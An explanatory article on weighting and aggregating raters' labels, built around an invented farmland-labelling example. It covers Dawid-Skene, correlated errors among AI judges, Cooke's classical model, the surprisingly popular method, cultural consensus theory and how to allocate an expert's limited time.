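If a local expert is right 90% of the time and four generalists are each right 60% of the time, the expert's weight is ln(9) = 2.20 and each generalist's is ln(1.5) = 0.41, or 1.62 for all four. If the expert says that a plot is farmed and all four generalists say it isn't, the expert wins, and she is right in 64% of such cases. It would take six generalists, all in agreement, to outvote her. With equal votes, this panel would be right only 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to ask the expert alone.

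The formula assumes that both answers are equally common and that the raters' errors are independent. Berend and Kontorovich regard only the second as truly restrictive, because a developer can easily estimate how common each answer is and correct for it. The correction can be large. If only 10% of plots are farmed, the "not farmed" side starts with an extra 2.20, and the plot in the example has a 16% chance of being farmed.

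The developer has to estimate each rater's accuracy, p, from items with known answers. A rater who gets five out of five right has an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight. A simple fix is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every rater's record, which makes this rater's odds 6 to 1 and the weight ln 6, or about 1.79. For very small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, p − 0.5, but it can't make full use of one very good expert. An expert with 90% accuracy would get a weight of 0.4 and four generalists with 60% accuracy would get 0.1 each, so the vote would be tied if all four disagreed with the expert and backed the same answer.

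### Estimating accuracy without known answers

Many developers have no known answers at all. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate the raters' error rates anyway. They had patients' records in mind, but it works the same way for plots of land:

1. Give each plot the label that most raters chose, as a provisional answer. (*Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018), a quicker version of the algorithm, starts like this too.)
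2. Compare each rater with the provisional answers. Work out how often the rater says "farmed" when the provisional answer is "farmed", and how often when it is "not farmed". Also work out what share of plots is farmed.
3. Use these rates to calculate a new probability that each plot is farmed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. Multiply the share of plots that are farmed by the probability that each rater would give the label they gave if the plot were farmed:

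F = P(farmed) × P(label 1 | farmed) × P(label 2 | farmed) × …

Then do the same for "not farmed" to get N. The probability that the plot is farmed is F / (F + N).

The algorithm is good at finding careless raters. Someone who labels plots at random says "farmed" equally often whatever the provisional answer is, so their labels multiply F and N by the same factor and don't affect the result. The algorithm also tracks missed fields separately from wrongly marked ones, so it can use a rater who misses many fields but is always right about the ones she marks.

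### Twenty fallow fields

An invented example shows where the algorithm goes wrong. Of a district's 100 plots, 30 have standing crops, 20 are fallow fields, and 50 have never been farmed. The evaluation counts fallow fields as farmed. Four generalists working from satellite images give identical labels and miss all 20 fallow fields. A local expert labels every plot correctly.

The majority label is "not farmed" for every fallow field, so the provisional answers in step 1 are the same as the generalists' labels. In step 2, each generalist matches these answers on all 100 plots, while the expert matches them on only 80. The estimated chance that a generalist labels a farmed plot "not farmed" is therefore zero, so in step 3, F is zero for a fallow field and its label stays "not farmed". Nothing changes in the next round, and the algorithm stops.

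| Rater | True accuracy | Accuracy according to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Each generalist | 80% | 100% |
| Local expert | 100% | 80% |

(Most software smooths these estimates slightly, so the generalists would end up near 100% instead of exactly there.)

The model's independence assumption fails here. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a tutorial on such methods, explains that the model treats raters' answers as independent once the true label is given. Under that assumption, one generalist's mistake on a plot doesn't change the chance that the others will make it too. Each generalist misses 20 of the 50 farmed plots, or 40%. If their mistakes were independent, all four would miss the same farmed plot only 0.4⁴ = 2.6% of the time, or about one of the 50. In fact, all four miss the same 20. Under the model, it is therefore far more likely that those plots aren't farmed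 and that the expert keeps making mistakes.

Hiring a fifth generalist with the same training would make matters worse. The algorithm would have even more apparently independent evidence against the expert.

### AI judges that share their mistakes

Most recent research on weighting seems to concern AI judges rather than people from different regions. AI judges are still useful for studying shared errors, because researchers can run the same panel on thousands of items.

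Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, all now superseded. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference answers came from the majority of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could raise that to at most about 2.6.

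A majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items in the main dataset, while Dawid and Skene's algorithm was right on 70.7%. Weighting the judges by their accuracy on known answers gave 72.2%. If the judges' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right on about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

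Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagreed about, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But ambiguity isn't the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer.

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining mistakes can overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two chatbot replies was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent votes. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using judges from different companies didn't help much, since they shared about as many errors as judges from the same company.

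Adding five weaker open-weight models to six frontier ones doubled the number of effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. On one dataset, though, the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone. Adding independent votes may not improve a panel if the extra voters are often wrong.

Some methods try to account for the overlap between judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependence between judges directly, because shared training data and similar prompts can lead them to fail on the same items. *AGORA* (2026) gives more weight to reliable judges, and on three benchmarks its results correlated better with human ratings than those of other standard methods. But it learns the weights from the judges' scores alone, and according to the paper, the result inherits any bias that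 all the judges share.

That limit applies to people too. The developer needs some answers from outside a panel to find mistakes that the whole panel shares. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small trusted set of examples for this.

### Known-answer items and Cooke's classical model

A developer can visit some of the plots and weight the raters by their accuracy on those plots. Whether this corrects the answers for the 20 fallow fields depends on which plots the developer visits. In the table, each weight is ln((right + 1) / (wrong + 1)), where the added 1s are the two imaginary answers, one right and one wrong.

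| Twenty plots visited | Expert right | Each generalist right | Expert's weight | Generalists' total weight | Label for a fallow field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy plots | 20 | 20 | 3.04 | 12.18 | Not farmed |
| Random plots | 20 | 16 | 3.04 | 4.90 | Not farmed |
| Random plots, with the generalists counted as one vote | 20 | 16 | 3.04 | 1.22 | Farmed |
| Plots where the expert and generalists disagree | 20 | 0 | 3.04 | −12.18 | Farmed |

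Easy plots are the worst choice because everyone gets them right, so they can't be used to tell who understands fallow fields. They are also the most tempting choice, because a developer can establish their answers with little effort from a sharp image.

Random plots show correctly that the generalists are right 80% of the time, but the expert still loses, because the vote counts one shared opinion four times. Counting the generalists as a single vote fixes this. (The formula for effective votes gives the same result, since four raters with perfectly correlated errors are worth one.)

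Visiting disputed plots is the most direct way to answer the question, and it takes fewer than 20 visits. If each side were equally likely to be right, the expert would be right on all of the first five visits only 3% of the time. The negative weight in the last row means that a generalist's "not farmed" counts as evidence that the plot is farmed. That makes sense only for disputed plots, because using the same weights everywhere would reverse answers that all five raters had got right.

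The best-known system of this kind is Cooke's classical model, which covers numerical estimates. According to *Expert Elicitation*, an introduction to the method, experts answer the questions the researcher cares about and calibration questions from their field whose answers the researcher knows. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, explain that each expert gets a calibration score and an information score, which are combined into a weight.

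Suppose experts estimate what share of the land is fallow in each of 20 districts that have already been surveyed. For each district, they give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer, so about 18 of each expert's 20 ranges should contain it. An expert whose ranges contain the answer only 8 times is overconfident and gets a low calibration score. An expert who answers "0% to 90%" for every district would almost never miss, but would get a low information score. Most of the weight goes to experts who give narrow ranges that contain the answer about 90% of the time.

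Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared ways of making predictions from experts' estimates. Combining the experts' full ranges gave a 43% improvement with performance weights and 29% with equal weights. Asking the experts how unsure they were therefore gave two-thirds of the benefit, even without weighting them by performance.

The calibration questions need the same care as the visited plots. An expert's field can be far too broad a basis for choosing them. An agronomist might do very well on 20 questions about maize yields in Kenya and know little about fallow land in Mali. Writing good questions also takes a lot of work, and Hanea and Nane call the method fairly demanding.

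If nobody can visit the site or look up the answer, a developer may use a trusted expert's labels as the known answers. *MENLO* (2025), a test of how native-like AI responses sound, used three annotators from an outside vendor in each of 47 languages. It also trained one expert in each of 43 languages and used the expert's labels as the standard for finding the other annotators' errors and blind spots. This can catch careless work, but an annotator who is right when the expert is wrong will look unreliable. Having a second expert label a few items in each language would show how often that might be happening.

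### Different weights in different regions

A rater can be an expert in one region and a generalist in the next, so using a single weight for that rater across all regions is often wrong. Calculating a separate weight for each region would account for this difference, but each weight would then depend on very few known answers.

Suppose a rater is right about 80% of all known-answer plots but only one out of four in Ethiopia. Taken literally, that is an accuracy of 25% and a negative weight, which is a lot to conclude from four plots. Partial pooling combines the regional result with the overall one:

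estimate = (right answers in the region + m × overall accuracy) / (known answers in the region + m)

The number m sets how many plots of evidence the overall accuracy counts as. With m = 10, the rater's estimated accuracy in Ethiopia is (1 + 8) / (4 + 10) = 64%, which gives her a small positive weight. If she had labeled 10 of 40 plots there correctly, the estimate would be (10 + 8) / (40 + 10) = 36%, and the developer would have good reason to stop using her Ethiopian labels.

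*Bayesian modeling of multi-species labeling errors in ecological studies* (2024) tested a similar approach with species in place of regions, since someone who knows one bird well may not know another. In its simulations, models that pooled information estimated annotators' abilities much better than models that did not, especially when each annotator had provided few labels. When labels were very scarce, a simple pooled model also did better than one that accounted for which birds tend to occur together.

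Pooling underrates the local experts the developer is trying to find. A herder who knows one district perfectly and guesses everywhere else might have an overall accuracy of 60%. After five right answers out of five in her own district, her estimate there is only (5 + 6) / (5 + 10) = 73%. The developer can reduce this problem by comparing her with other residents of the district instead of with her own results elsewhere, or by giving her more known-answer plots there.

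The regions also have to match whatever causes the mistakes. If generalists fail on fallow fields in every province, separate weights for each province will not help, but separate weights for bare and green plots might.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Another method is meant to find knowledgeable people without relying on known answers. Each person gives the answer they think is right and predicts what other people will say. The answer that is more popular than people predicted wins, even if most people chose a different one. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017) introduced this "surprisingly popular" method.

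The standard example is "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" The capital is Harrisburg, but many people answer yes because Philadelphia is a large and famous city. Suppose 65% answer yes, and predict on average that 80% of people will do the same. The 35% who answer no know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know that the mistake is common, and predict that 70% will say yes. The average prediction is 0.65 × 80 + 0.35 × 70 = 76.5%. Only 65% say yes, so the correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular.

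The method can also favour the majority's answer. When researchers asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, the correct answer, "yes", was more popular than people had predicted.

McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, explain the logic in terms of possible worlds. A 60% vote for an answer can be evidence against it if 80% would have voted for it had it been true. People's predictions of how others will vote help estimate the second figure.

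According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting in tests on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It can also correct experts. Art professionals tended to price works too low, perhaps because a low price is a safe guess for a piece they don't recognise. The few who recognised an expensive work could expect their colleagues to underprice it, so their predictions made the higher price surprisingly popular.

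The method could help with the fallow fields. For one of those fields, each of the four generalists says "not farmed" and predicts that 5% of raters will say "farmed". The expert says "farmed" but predicts only 25%, because she knows that outsiders usually miss fallow land. The average prediction is 9%, but one rater in five (20%) says "farmed", so "farmed" wins because it is more common than predicted. If the lone vote had come from a generalist who had mistaken scrub for crops, he would probably have expected others to see crops too. If he predicted 90%, the average would be 22%, which is above the actual 20%, and "not farmed" would win.

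Five raters are far too few for this method, since one odd prediction could change the result. Someone who is confidently wrong and expects to be outvoted would look just like the expert. The method also fails if the expert doesn't know what outsiders see. MIT quotes the economist Aurélien Baillon on an extreme case, in which people know nothing about each other's views and predict an even split. The surprisingly popular answer is then the same as the majority answer.

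This method works best on factual questions that some people know the answer to, such as whether a particular word is a slur in Australia. It can't determine whether a post is offensive.

### Cultural consensus theory

Before choosing weights, a developer may want to know whether the raters are answering the same question. Anthropologists developed cultural consensus theory to study beliefs that a group shares, such as which illnesses are contagious. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) compares inferring these beliefs to working out the answer key to a test while using it to grade the test takers.

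In the simplest version, each person has a "competence" d, the share of questions to which they know the group's answer. They guess the rest. On yes-or-no questions, guesses agree half the time, so the analysis first corrects for that:

corrected agreement = 2 × (share of matching answers) − 1

If there is a single answer key, the corrected agreement between two people should be the product of their competences, d₁ × d₂. For competences of 0.8 and 0.5, that is 0.40, which means that 70% of their answers match. The researcher puts the figures for every pair into a table and looks for the set of competences that best reproduces it. The researcher then weights people's answers by competence, as *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) describes, to produce the consensus key.

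The table also provides a test of whether there is a single key. Its first eigenvalue measures how much of the agreement one set of competences can explain, and its second measures the strongest pattern left over. By convention, a ratio of at least 3 to 1 means that the raters share one key. The following panels each have 100 raters in two groups:

| Sizes of the two groups | Matching answers within each group | Matching answers between groups | Ratio | Result of the test |
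|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 80% | 70% | 5.0 | One key |
| 50 and 50 | 80% | 55% | 1.4 | More than one key |
| 86 and 14 | 80% | 55% | 6.4 | One key |

The last two rows have the same disagreements, but the test misses them in the last row because the second group is small. A representative panel of 100 Singaporeans would include about 14 Malays, so it could pass this test even if Malay and other raters agreed barely more often than chance. Recruiting extra Malay raters until the groups were about equal in size would fix this.

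McCoy and Prelec's data show that the ratio is only a rough guide. It was below 3 in four of their eight datasets, and a Bayesian version of the method still did well on some of those. Its estimates of people's competence correlated at 0.74 with their actual accuracy, so agreement can be a good clue to knowledge when the group as a whole knows something. But the method was sensitive to how the researchers coded the answers. When they swapped "true" and "false" for half the questions, its performance fell to about chance in four of the seven studies.

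A high ratio doesn't mean that the shared key is correct, either. The art professionals had a ratio of 8.9, although they tended to price works too low. In the fallow-field example, the panel passes the test easily, but the generalists have an estimated competence of 1 and the expert 0.6. These correspond to accuracies of 100% and 80%, the same wrong figures that Dawid and Skene's algorithm gives.

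The same caution applies to AI raters. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) had a language model play four people from each of 20 countries and judge 310 moral dilemmas per country. For both models tested, all 20 panels passed, with typical ratios above 22, and pairs of personas gave the same answer about 95% of the time. A single model produced each panel, so its four personas were unlikely to disagree much. The test doesn't show that real people in those countries would give the same answers.

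If a panel fails the test, a weighted average of all its members has little meaning. The developer can write a separate answer key for each group, or decide openly how many seats each group gets, as in jury learning.

### Discussion and the risk of deferring to status

Adjudication lets the local expert explain the reason for an answer, which no voting rule can do. The expert could tell the generalists that farmers in this district rest a field every third year, and that the old furrows are visible in images from the previous season. The generalists could then check the older images themselves, and might correct all 20 fields after discussing only two or three.

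The group may follow the most senior person instead of the best evidence. In an evaluation of satellite maps, the senior person might be the image analyst who runs the project, while the local expert is a farm adviser on a short contract. Her 90% accuracy is of no use if she defers to the analyst in the meeting, whereas a vote would at least record her judgment.

This is fairly easy to check if everyone writes down an answer before the discussion. Suppose the raters discuss 20 disputed plots and the group adopts the analyst's first answer on 19 of them. If visits show that she was right about only 10, her status probably decided the outcome. Before the group changes a label, raters should also have to point to something the others can check, such as an older image or a planting calendar. A third person could settle the remaining disputes by reading the arguments without the names.

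*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which draws on interviews with people who run annotation projects, found that many struggled to decide whether to combine labels at all, a decision that comes before how to weight them. Several believed some of their items were truly ambiguous but needed a single label for the system they were building. A team in that position could at least record which items are ambiguous, so that somebody can later score the system without them.

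Voting takes less time than adjudication and is good enough when mistakes are mostly independent slips. Adjudication is worth the extra time when one rater may know a fact that the others don't.

### Where to spend a few hours of expert time

A local expert usually has time for only a fraction of the items, so the developer has to choose which ones she sees. Waldner, Schucknecht and colleagues tested one way to choose them when they compared cropland labels from experts and volunteers.

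They used volunteers' labels where the volunteers agreed and kept the experts' labels elsewhere. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the volunteers' answers. For yes-or-no votes, this is √(s(1 − s)), where s is the share who say yes. It is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.3 when nine out of ten do, and 0.5 when the volunteers are evenly split.

They then used the merged labels to measure the accuracy of two global cropland maps. In their poster, overall accuracy stayed steady until volunteers had replaced 60% of the expert labels. *Conflation of expert and crowd reference data*, the published article, reports that volunteers could replace 70% with little or no effect on the accuracy estimates. A team that can afford 1,000 expert labels could therefore have volunteers label 700 sites and get about three expert labels for each of the other 300.

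This is a sensible use of expert time, but because most land isn't cropland, volunteers could miss a fair number of fields without changing the overall accuracy much. The method also never sends the expert a site on which all the volunteers make the same mistake. The 20 fallow fields would have a standard deviation of zero, as would most of the British and Irish pastures that nearly every player in Cropland Capture took for crops.

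The developer should therefore keep some of the expert's time for plots on which the volunteers agree. Suppose there are 1,000 plots, the volunteers disagree about 100, and the expert can label 150. She could label all 100 disputed plots and 50 chosen at random from the other 900. If the volunteers are wrong about 5% of the plots they agree on, she has a 92% chance of finding at least one mistake. If she finds none, the error rate among the 900 could still be as high as about 6%, or 54 plots.

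One mistake can reveal a pattern. If the expert finds a fallow field that everyone else missed, she can explain how to recognise one, and the volunteers can recheck all the bare plots. James notes that new annotators become more consistent with structured feedback and well-chosen examples, so the expert may do more good by teaching for an hour than by adding 50 more labels.

Random checks also let the developer score a system without trusting the volunteers at all. Suppose the system is right about 60 of the 100 disputed plots and 45 of the 50 random ones. Its estimated accuracy on the whole set is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 90% = 87%. With only 50 random plots, the margin of error is about 7 points either way. That is wide, but the estimate handles the fallow fields correctly. A score based on all 1,000 plots would look more precise but would count every fallow field the system got right as a mistake.
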